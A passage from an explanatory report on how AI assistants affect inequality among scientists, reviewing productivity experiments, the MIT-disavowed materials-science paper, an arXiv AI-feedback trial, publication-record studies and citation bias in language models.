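Events since then partly support this forecast. The June order came within weeks, and both companies still reserve their models with the strongest hacking abilities for approved customers. But the order ended in less than three weeks, and by November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to any subscriber.

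Leicht also wrote that the best models had been getting more expensive for years. But when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it charged $10 for every million tokens the model read and $50 for every million it wrote, under half of what the restricted model before it had cost. Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5, and GPT-6.2 Astra is likewise a fifth cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI told some subscribers that it would reduce how much agent work their $200 plan included, then cancelled the reduction and doubled the lower allowance.

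Lower token prices do not necessarily make AI assistants cheaper to use, because the cost also depends on how many tokens a researcher uses. If the price falls by a fifth while an agent comes to use three times as many tokens on a typical task, the task costs 2.4 times as much. Wheeler warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for work that lasts for days and says it can coordinate more than a thousand other agents. Few subscriptions would cover much work on that scale, so it will mostly be done by researchers with a budget for tokens.

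## Experiments: who gains most when people are given the same tool

Prices and restrictions determine which AI tools Ines and Tomas can get, but not who would gain more from the same tool. Researchers test this by giving an AI tool to some people and not to others, then comparing how much weaker and stronger performers gain. Most of the well-known experiments took place between 2022 and 2024, with models much weaker than today's, and few participants were scientists.

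### Short tasks, where weaker performers caught up

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, tested ChatGPT on 453 college-educated professionals, including grant writers, consultants and data analysts. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a short report. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The others signed up for a text editor that hardly any of them used. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

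ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. It also made people's results more alike. The correlation between people's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and only 0.14 with it. Among people who used ChatGPT for the second task, those with low first grades improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high first grades stayed about where they were.

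The gap narrowed because ChatGPT wrote most of the text. A third of the people who were offered it handed in its first answer unedited, and most of those who edited changed little. On average, people who used ChatGPT got no higher grades than its unedited text did. As an example with invented grades, suppose Tomas would score 3 on his own, Ines would score 6, and ChatGPT's draft would score 6. If both hand in the draft, Tomas gains three points and Ines gains none.

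This levelling happens only when the tool can do nearly the whole task from a short description. Noy and Zhang chose tasks that needed no inside knowledge or precise facts, and they expected ChatGPT to save less time in real jobs. Of the participants who were not using it at work two weeks later, about a third said it was no use there, mostly because it lacked information about their particular customers or products. Much of a scientist's writing depends on similarly specific knowledge.

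The grades also don't measure the time the stronger writers saved, which was about ten minutes, the same as for the weaker writers. The experiment gave them nothing else to do with the time, but Ines could spend it on another paper. AI could therefore make the quality of researchers' papers more equal without making the number they write more equal.

Workplace studies found a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that productivity in this study rose by 15% on average, mostly among less experienced and less skilled workers. The most experienced workers gained less, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. The review also reports that AI note-taking saves time mainly for doctors who were slow at writing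 notes.

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants at Boston Consulting Group did 18 tasks designed to resemble their daily work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI raised their productivity by 12 to 25%, and weaker performers again gained more.

Cui and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The companies chose at random who would first get GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. Programmers who used it completed about 26% more pull requests, which are packages of finished code submitted for review. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced programmers were more likely to take up Copilot and seemed to gain more from it.

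The Microsoft trial also gives some evidence on what happens after an access lag ends. Only 8.5% of the programmers with access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, so the gap in access at first produced hardly any gap in use. Microsoft opened Copilot to the rest in April 2023, about eight months after the first group got access. By January 2024, 75.6% of the first group had tried it, compared with 64.0% of the second group. The second group had had less time to try it, which explains part of the difference, but a gap in use remained nine months after everyone had access.

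### Tasks that depend on judgement

Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant that offered business advice. They found that it helped businesses that were already doing well and hurt weaker ones.

Business advice differs from a press release because the owner has to decide which suggestions to follow. In an invented example, two owners use the same free assistant, which makes ten suggestions. Three would each earn $100 and seven would each lose $50. One owner can recognise a good suggestion, so she picks one and earns $100. The other picks at random and loses $5 on average, since 0.3 × $100 − 0.7 × $50 = −$5.

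Research includes both kinds of task. When Tomas asks an assistant to correct his English, he can usually accept the result, much as the professionals accepted ChatGPT's drafts. But if he asks for twenty hypotheses and has money to test only two, how much he gains depends on which two he picks.

Expertise can also make a tool less useful. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The investigators decided at random for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

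This result conflicts with the earlier studies on whether AI helps, but not on whom it helps most. If AI slows experts down and speeds beginners up, the gap between them narrows. The trial included no beginners, so it cannot show whether this happens.

The programmers misjudged the effect badly. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Self-reports may still be too high. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. The seven hours a week that scientists told Codreanu and colleagues they were saving may also be too high. Such errors could also distort the comparison of Ines with Tomas. If confident people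 overestimate their gains more, a survey will show a use gap that does not exist.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time AI shortened tasks by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and both probably underestimate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

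Participants who hold back tasks can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI shortens six of them by 10% and four by 80%. The average saving is 38%, but if the programmer submits only the first six, the trial finds a saving of 10%. People who stay out of a trial distort comparisons between people in a similar way. If Ines will not work without AI and Tomas does not mind, the trial will include only him, and the largest gains will not appear in the data.

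Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, avoided this problem by using work records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output rose by less. With agents, the delay was in code review, where reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes. Because firms chose when to adopt AI, this evidence is weaker than a lottery would give, but unlike the trials with individuals, it covers whole companies. In a laboratory, the equivalent of these reviewers would be colleagues who can check an agent's analysis. If Ines has several such colleagues and Tomas has none, he may have to check the agent's work himself and lose much of the time it saves.

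### The materials-science paper that MIT disavowed

For a few months, researchers appeared to have much stronger evidence that AI widens gaps between scientists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, claimed to have data on 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large American company. According to the paper, the company gave randomly chosen teams an AI tool that proposed new materials, in three waves starting in May 2022.

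Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes of new products. The gains were supposedly very unequal, with the output of the top tenth of scientists rising by 81% and the bottom third gaining very little.

The paper's explanation was that the tool took over most of the work of thinking up materials, so scientists spent more time deciding which of its suggestions to test. It said the best scientists used their knowledge of the field to pick good candidates, while others wasted effort on materials that did not work. Some supposedly chose no better than at random. The paper also said that the company later dismissed 3% of its researchers, and that 83% of those dismissed were in the bottom quarter for this kind of judgement.

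These claims covered several steps in the argument about cumulative advantage. They described real scientists, a random rollout, a gap in use despite equal access, effects on patents and products, and job losses among people who used the tool badly. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic reported on the paper, according to Futurism, and other researchers cited it as evidence that AI helps those already ahead.

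In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data in Toner-Rodgers's paper, or in the truth of the research. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) explains that the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanked, had taken their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in February. According to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*, an outside computer scientist had raised the concerns first. MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing what the review found. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at the university, and Acemoglu and Autor asked people to stop relying on the paper's findings.

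Without the paper, the case for compounding has no large randomised trial in which the best scientists gained most from AI, and no measurement of whether judgement was the cause. The example of the ten suggestions still makes the idea plausible, but its figures are invented, so it cannot show how common such situations are in research. The remaining evidence is less direct. Otis and colleagues studied businesses. Yu found that highly cited scientists made better use of AlphaFold 2, but that is one specialised tool, and access to it was not randomly assigned.

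If the data are worthless, they can't show whether AI helps weaker or stronger scientists more, so the disavowal doesn't support the opposite view either. Anyone reading work on AI and science from late 2024 or 2025 should check whether a claim that top scientists benefit most comes from this paper, because several citations of it can look like several independent findings.

Even genuine data of this kind would have shown compounding only with evidence that the best scientists' early gains brought them better tools, more staff or more money, and that these raised their output again.

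### AI feedback on 31,020 manuscripts

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest genuine experiment on scientists, in which researchers were emailed AI-written comments on papers they had recently posted on arXiv. Comments from colleagues are an advantage that money alone does not buy. A student in a famous department can show a draft to several experts before posting it, while someone in a small department may have nobody to ask.

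Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,340 preprints, posted between January and June 2024 in 150 fields, to receive feedback or not. They excluded papers whose authors had posted a new version before the feedback emails went out, since the feedback could not have prompted those changes. That left 15,542 papers in the feedback group and 15,478 in the comparison group. Authors in the feedback group received an email with a private link to a review of their paper, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check, while authors in the comparison group received nothing.

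Over the next month, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 new versions each, compared with 0.039 in the comparison group. The feedback group's average was 12.55% higher, a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. This amounts to one additional revision for every 200 papers, or about 80 across the whole feedback group.

The average includes authors who ignored the email. If only one in five authors read the comments (an invented figure), the effect on those who did would be five times as large, or one additional revision for every 40 papers. Many authors would also wait for a journal's reviews before posting a new version, and a one-month window would miss those later changes.

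Wang and colleagues then divided the papers in four ways, and each time found a significant effect only in the less advantaged group.

| Group with a significant effect | Relative increase in revisions | P-value in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| No contacted author in a country with English as an official language | 19.9% | 0.98 |
| Papers with fewer references | 26.4% | 0.63 |
| Authors with a lower h-index | 20.2% | 0.31 |
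| Authors earlier in their careers | 18.9% | 0.28 |

The h-index combines how many papers an author has with how often others cite them. A P-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the feedback had no effect. The high values in the last column therefore indicate no clear effect in the more advantaged groups. Wang and colleagues call this "a consistent equalizing pattern".

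The pattern is weaker than it looks, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ. Suppose a treatment raises scores by 25 points in one group and by 10 in another, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the 15-point difference between them has a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily produce it. Noy and Zhang tested the difference between the groups directly and found it highly significant. In their main text, Wang and colleagues give a separate P-value for each group and no test of the difference.

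A rough version of the missing test is possible for language, where the contrast is sharpest. The revision rates and the number of papers suggest a standard error of about 0.0023 for the overall effect of 0.005. Splitting the papers into two groups and subtracting one effect from the other at least doubles the standard error, to about 0.0047. The effect was 0.007 in the non-English group and close to zero in the other, so the difference is about one and a half standard errors, while researchers usually want about two. The data therefore suggest, but do not establish, a larger effect for authors outside English-speaking countries.

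The agreement between the four comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems because they overlap. Authors early in their careers usually have a low h-index, so two of the table's rows largely describe the same people. The groups are also imperfect measures of advantage. A university in Nigeria counts as English-dominant because English is an official language there, while one in Switzerland does not. A paper may have few references because its author knows the literature poorly, or because it is a short mathematical proof.

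If the difference is real, it could have several causes. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that less connected authors had more problems left to fix. These authors may also have been more likely to open an email about their work from researchers at well-known American universities. And because the comparison group received no email, the email may have just reminded some authors to upload a corrected version they already had. Wang and colleagues think attention alone is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the feedback also changed what authors did later.

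That later change was in AI use. Among authors whose earlier papers showed little sign of AI writing, AI wrote an estimated 15.0% of the text in their new abstracts over the following year, compared with 14.2% in the comparison group. The effect was again clearest among authors outside English-speaking countries. Noy and Zhang found a similar but larger effect. Two months after their experiment, 42% of the people they had introduced to ChatGPT had used it at work in the previous week, compared with 27% of the others. A single introduction can therefore raise use for some time, although the arXiv effect was less than one percentage point.

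More revisions do not mean better papers, since an author might correct an error or might add a paragraph on ethics because the AI feedback suggested one. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions and found little difference between the groups in surface edits such as grammar. Substantive changes were somewhat more common after feedback, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory and the evidence only suggestive. They tracked revisions and later AI use, but not whether the feedback helped papers get into journals or brought their authors citations or grants.

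The trial also removed most of the differences in skill that separate AI users in practice. Every author in the feedback group got comments from the same system without writing a prompt, choosing a model or paying for it. The trial is therefore a good test of what a public service could do for researchers like Tomas, but weaker evidence of what happens when Ines spends a month working with an agent that has access to her data and Tomas pastes his draft into a free chatbot.

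### When people get different tools

A trial that gives everyone the same tool holds access constant, so it measures the use gap. In the two-lab model, an assistant that would narrow Ines's lead over Tomas if both had the same version could still widen it if hers were better. Testing for that effect requires giving people different tools.

In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

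This design also avoids the problem that ended METR's earlier trials, because nobody in either group has to work without AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the 2025 trial, argues that investigators will probably never again compare programmers with and without AI, because so many now use it. Investigators can still compare better and worse models, which is closer to the choice that researchers face.

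The difference in results could be smaller than the difference in speed. Suppose the script takes 100 minutes to run at first, and both groups find the largest improvements early. People with the weaker model might cut the run time to 22 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the stronger model might reach 22 minutes after 4.4 hours, but only get down to 20 by the end of the eight hours. A journal's editors might see little difference between those two results, but the time saved would matter more in a race to publish first. If the ratio of 1.8 held for a whole research problem, and the chance of a solution were the same each day, as in the earlier example of two labs, Ines would finish first about 64% of the time.

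There are good reasons not to apply the figure so widely. The pilot covered a single task lasting one working day, and participants did not choose the problem. An agent can also try a change to a script, measure whether it runs faster, and keep the change if it does, but it cannot test a theory of why a drug fails that way. Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 5.5, which comes with today's $20 plan, so the difference between current plans may be smaller than in the pilot.

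*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes a broader experiment of this type. More than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts were again assigned at random, this time to work with one of thirteen models or with none. The design can measure how much each improvement in models helps the people who get it, and therefore how much others lose by getting it later. But the tasks took 26 minutes on average, too short for anyone to run out of agent time, and most participants came from an online panel.

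To compare Ines with Tomas, a trial would have to vary both access and skill. It could randomly assign strong and weak researchers a large or small AI budget, producing four groups. Comparing strong and weak researchers on the same budget would show the use gap, and comparing equally skilled researchers on different budgets would show the effect of access. Comparing strong researchers on large budgets with weak ones on small budgets would be closest to what happens outside experiments.

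Such a trial would also have to last long enough for researchers to receive rewards such as grants. Following them through even one round of grants would mean keeping some of them on a weaker tool for a year or more, and Microsoft had to end its trial early because the programmers without Copilot were asking for access. The results could also change as more people in a field get the tool. A grant proposal that improves by 10% may win if only its author has the assistant, but may still lose if every competitor has it too.

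## What publication records show since ChatGPT

Most of the experiments ended within weeks, before the help participants received could lead to a grant or a job. Databases of papers cover millions of authors over years of their careers. However, they cannot show how authors who used AI would have done without it, so researchers have to compare those authors with others who appear not to have used it.

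### More papers after adoption

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). After authors began writing with AI, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using it.

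To find the users, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, much as Bao and colleagues had done with ChatGPT, and looked for the words that became more common. The team counted an author as an adopter from the month of their first paper whose abstract contained enough of these words. They then compared the change in each adopter's output after that month with the change among similar non-adopters. Comparing authors with their own past keeps people who have always written a lot from inflating the result. The team also left out core AI research, which was growing quickly for other reasons.

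The method's main weakness is in dating adoption, because it can identify adopters only when they post a paper. Suppose Ines finishes a long project in 2023 and writes it up in five papers over the next year, without using AI. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of papers, there is a 14% chance that it flags at least one of hers, compared with 3% for Tomas, who posts only one. A false flag would also date her adoption to a busy period, so her output would look low before adoption and high after it. A correct flag can create the same misleading pattern if she had ChatGPT polish one of the five papers but would have written them all anyway.

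Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption may follow productivity in this way, and that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. The increase persisted when they changed the detection method and the threshold, so a quirk of one detector is unlikely to explain it. These checks do not show whether adoption or higher productivity came first.

The gains were largest among authors who probably found it hardest to write in English, which the team inferred from names and institutions. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0% more papers on arXiv, 89.3% more on bioRxiv and 88.9% more on SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Names are a rough guide to language, since someone with a Chinese surname at a Canadian university may have grown up speaking English. Authors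 with Asian names gained more in Asia than in English-speaking countries on both bioRxiv and SSRN, but only the bioRxiv difference was statistically significant.

### Which authors gain most

Peer-reviewed articles usually count for more in a career than preprints. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They picked twelve words that had spread rapidly since ChatGPT's release. They classified researchers as AI-assisted writers if these words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts after 2022 than before. They then paired each AI-assisted writer with a researcher who had a similar record before ChatGPT but no such increase.

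The AI-assisted writers published 19% more articles than their partners in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The average researcher in the sample published 0.64 articles in 2022, so a 72% gain is about half an article a year.

Part of this gain may come from how the researchers classified people. Suppose AI has no effect on output, and half of 1,000 researchers publish one article after 2022 while half publish two. None used the twelve words before, and each new article has a 30% chance of containing one. The method would then classify 150 of the one-article researchers as AI-assisted, but 255 of the two-article researchers, because each had two chances. The AI-assisted group would average 1.63 articles and the others 1.41, a 15% gap that AI did not cause. The twelve words also became more common each year, so someone who published in 2025 was more likely to be classified as AI-assisted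 than someone who published only in 2023. That alone would make the apparent effect grow over time.

Filimonovic and colleagues tried several other definitions and samples, and the estimate for 2025 stayed between about 52% and 88%. But every definition relies on articles published after ChatGPT's release, so none removes this problem. The true gain is probably smaller than 72%, though these figures don't show by how much.

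Comparisons between groups are safer if the classification problem inflates each group's estimate by about the same amount. In 2025 the gain was 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English, such as China, Japan and Indonesia, and 57% in English-speaking countries. It was 82% for researchers who had first published within the previous seven years, and 64% for more senior ones. The difference by career stage is less certain, because that problem is worse for people who publish little, as many junior researchers do.

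A researcher whose output grows by a larger percentage can still fall further behind in the number of papers published. Suppose Tomas used to publish 0.4 articles a year and Ines, who is more senior, published one. If his output rose by 82% and hers by 64%, they would publish 0.73 and 1.64. The ratio of her output to his would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, so the gap would narrow by the measure used in the two-lab model. But her lead would grow from 0.6 to 0.9 articles a year, and a hiring committee that counts articles would see that wider gap.

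*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the biomedical study mentioned at the start, also looked at how much researchers published. Authors in English-speaking countries published more than authors elsewhere, but the gap was clear only among those whose use of AI had hardly grown. It was not statistically significant among those whose use had grown most. The arXiv feedback trial, which, unlike this study, assigned AI help at random, also found its clearest effect outside English-speaking countries.

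The headline growth rates in the biomedical study exaggerate the difference in AI use between countries. Liu and colleagues report that AI-generated text rose from 4% to 20% of the text in non-English-speaking countries, an increase of about 400%, and from 6% to 17% in English-speaking ones, an increase of 183%. The starting values come from 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, so they are probably mostly detection errors. The increases of 16 and 11 percentage points are a better guide, and by 2024 the two groups were not far apart.

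The evidence on gender seems contradictory. Filimonovic and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing was associated with the same 72% gain for women and men. But they cite Tang and colleagues (2025), who found that men's output of SSRN preprints grew faster than women's after ChatGPT's release, widening the gender gap.

Both findings can be true, because Tang and colleagues studied men and women in general, whether or not they used AI, while Filimonovic and colleagues compared users with non-users of the same gender. Suppose AI raises every user's output by 72%, and 40% of men but only 30% of women use it. Men's average output then rises by 29% and women's by 22%, although AI helps each user equally. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) offers some evidence of such a difference in use. It covered scientists who write code, and women reported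 using AI less than men, although the overall test for gender differences fell just short of significance. Unequal use is a likely explanation but not the only possible one, because one output study counted preprints and the other counted peer-reviewed articles.

### Better journals and more citations

Extra articles help a career more if they appear in journals that hiring committees respect. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average standing of the journals where AI-assisted writers published rose by only about 1%. The standing of their best journal each year rose by 5%, and that of their worst fell by 3%.

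Publishing more tends to widen this range by itself, because each extra article is another chance of an unusually high or low placement. With the number of articles held constant, the fall at the bottom was no longer statistically significant, but the best placement was still 2.8% better. Average placement also improved by 2.3% for authors in countries linguistically distant from English and hardly changed for those in English-speaking countries. Better prose therefore seems to have helped authors like Tomas reach slightly better journals as well as write more, if English was what held them back.

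The number of articles that AI-assisted writers published in the top 5% of journals rose by 81% relative to their partners. Leading journals do not have 81% more space, so some of these articles must have displaced other people's. Suppose the two groups used to share 100 places equally and now hold 64 and 36. The AI-assisted writers then have about 80% more places than their partners, but only 28% more than they had before. The rest of the difference comes from the 14 places their partners lost. Filimonovic and colleagues considered the opposite problem, that AI-assisted writers might help their coauthors in the comparison group, which would make the estimate too low. When they removed those coauthors, the estimated gain in total output rose to as much as 88%.

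Citations take years to accumulate, so there is less evidence on them. Filimonovic and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues found ChatGPT-assisted preprints got more views and downloads than others, but no more citations.

The claim that Western authors gain more citations from AI than other authors comes from *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, which covers about 238,000 computer science articles. Khan and colleagues used software to score how human-like the writing was. After ChatGPT's release, the average score fell by about 6% of a standard deviation, a very small change. It fell slightly more in the East than in the West, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). When the software instead labelled each article as human or AI, adoption did not clearly differ between East and West (p = 0.139). The writing changed most in Africa, much less in Asia and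 hardly at all in North America.

The citation result is weaker still, because Western authors' extra penalty for human-like prose dates from before ChatGPT. In the regression, this extra penalty shrank from −1.18 to about −0.03 after ChatGPT's release. The change is uncertain (p = 0.134), but if it is real, the extra penalty nearly disappeared once people could use ChatGPT. The analysis also compares articles written in different styles rather than following authors as they adopt AI, so it cannot show how adoption affected anyone's citations.

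Khan and colleagues also found that after ChatGPT's release, countries became more likely to cite others in their own region, and only three of 25 countries at the edge of the citation network moved closer to its centre. Computer science had been shifting towards Asia for decades, so this does not show that AI pushed countries apart. But if better English were enough to bring authors into the centre of the field, more of those 25 countries should have moved closer.

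Scientists who use AI as a research method, rather than as a writing aid, show the largest recorded gains. Hao and colleagues report 3.02 times as many papers and 4.84 times as many citations for this group. That is about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so most of the lead in citations comes from publishing more. These methods include image classifiers and other techniques that scientists used long before chat assistants existed, so the figures are poor evidence of how a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT affects a career.

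The narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues found may matter more to Tomas. If AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, he will meet more competition there from groups that already own the data. A less crowded subject might suit him better, but fewer people would work on it and cite his papers.

### When good prose stops being a signal

Busy editors and reviewers have often treated clear, sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is. Among preprints with no sign of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published.

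Publication by mid-2024 is a rough measure of quality, because these preprints all dated from 2023 or later and many good ones would still have been under review. But the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Complex prose seems to be a poor guide to quality when AI may have written it.

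Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that editors and reviewers may therefore pay more attention to authors' reputations and institutions. That would cancel some of AI's benefit to Tomas, because an editor who no longer marks him down for awkward English might still do so for working at an unfamiliar institution. Schrepel makes a similar prediction, based on the growing number of submissions. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, offers the impressions of experienced people rather than measurements. One editor described inviting about five people to get two reviews, and the panel heard a warning that overwhelmed editors may fall back on authors they know.

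No one in this literature has directly measured whether reputation counts for more than it did before ChatGPT. The closest before-and-after evidence concerns language. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed almost 80,000 ICLR reviews and found that reviewers' comments on clarity were biased against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken, and that this bias changed only slightly after ChatGPT's release. If reviewers had been reacting only to clumsy sentences, the bias should have shrunk as authors began to edit with AI. Either few of those authors were using AI yet, or reviewers were responding to something else about the papers.

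*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reputation matters now. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post preprints, so a reviewer can often look up who wrote a paper. Among submissions to the 2026 conference that received a decision, 5,189 were on arXiv before reviewing began, and another 6,700 had no preprint before the decision.

Papers from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings with or without an available preprint, as one would expect if those institutions produce better papers on average. But ratings rose faster with prestige when a preprint was available. They rose by 0.071 points with a preprint and 0.050 without one for each step up a ten-step scale of institutions, averaged across a paper's authors. Over the whole scale, the difference comes to about 0.19 points on a rating scale from 0 to 10. That is small,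 but the effect was concentrated among borderline papers, where a small change can decide whether a paper is accepted.

Two things weaken the result. When Zhao and colleagues used only the first author's institution, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). Authors also choose whether to post a preprint, so if famous laboratories tend to post their best papers early, ratings would rise faster with prestige among preprinted papers even if no reviewer looked up a name.

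The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether reputation has become more important. Repeating it for each year since 2018 would test this directly. If reviewers rely more on names now that they can learn less from prose, the difference between papers with and without preprints should have grown after 2022.

Reviewers who use AI may introduce the same bias. Zhao and colleagues asked five language models to rate 600 papers, changing only the description of the author. Four of the five gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous senior researcher rather than a little-known one. *Prestige over merit* (2025) simulated reviews with a language model, which gave identical papers lower quality scores when they came from less prestigious institutions. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and less reliable. In both experiments the model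 was told who the author was, which would not happen in a properly anonymous review.

When journals run out of reviewers, they may also reject papers that nobody has read. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) points out that such a rejection is no evidence against the paper. But the rejection still hurts an unknown author more than a famous one, because readers will look at the famous author's preprint anyway.

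### Does AI send citations to the already famous?

The most cited 1% of authors received 21% of all citations by 2015, years before ChatGPT's release. AI could raise that share if it keeps recommending well-known papers. In experiments by Algaba and colleagues (2025), language models that generated reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues, according to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025). *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT also preferred highly cited work from well-known journals. However, ChatGPT favoured older papers in that study, while the models in Algaba and colleagues' experiments favoured recent ones.

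Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite when they looked at what people read and cited. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. The team compared visits to arXiv from Bing and Google before and after that date, in a set of 246 million views and downloads. Relative to Google's users, Bing's users opened books 26.3% more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. After authors began to write with AI, the works they cited were on average 0.38 years newer than before and had 2.3% less citation impact, relative to non-adopters.

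The studies measure different things. A model can favour famous papers and still broaden what a researcher cites, if the researcher's own habits were even narrower. Suppose the average paper in a field has 20 citations, the papers a model recommends average 200, and the papers the researcher would have cited without it average 250. An experiment that compares the model's recommendations with the field would show that it favours famous work, while a study of the researcher's reference lists would show that she cites less famous work after she starts using it.

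The models also found papers in different ways. A model that writes a reference list without searching is likely to produce the papers that appeared most often in its training data, which are usually famous, while a chatbot with a search engine can find a paper that hardly anyone has cited. Authors then decide which references to keep, and those who used AI only to polish an abstract may have found all their references without it.

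The age of the cited papers may also explain most of the change in citation impact that Kusumegi and colleagues found. If a typical reference is ten years old and has gained citations steadily, one that is 0.38 years younger will have about 4% fewer citations. The 2.3% fall is therefore evidence that adopters cited newer papers, but not that they looked beyond well-known ones. It is still evidence against the concern that AI would push researchers towards citing old, well-known papers.

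Most experiments on model recommendations have a different weakness, in that they can't show whether a model picks famous papers because they are famous or because they are better or more relevant. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, removed the signs of fame from 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic. They replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the dates and hid the journals and citation counts. Each of eleven models then wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

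The twelve most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% they would have received if the models had chosen at random. The models largely agreed on which papers to cite, even across companies. Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their combined choices were no more concentrated than random ones. One expert did most of those tasks, so the comparison reflects that person's taste more than that of experts in general.

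The models were not given the authors' names, so this experiment does not show that models favour famous authors. The results may reflect some titles having appeared in the training data, or the models having learned similar patterns for what a citable abstract looks like. All 120 papers had between 50 and 500 citations, so the test excluded both classics and unknown work.

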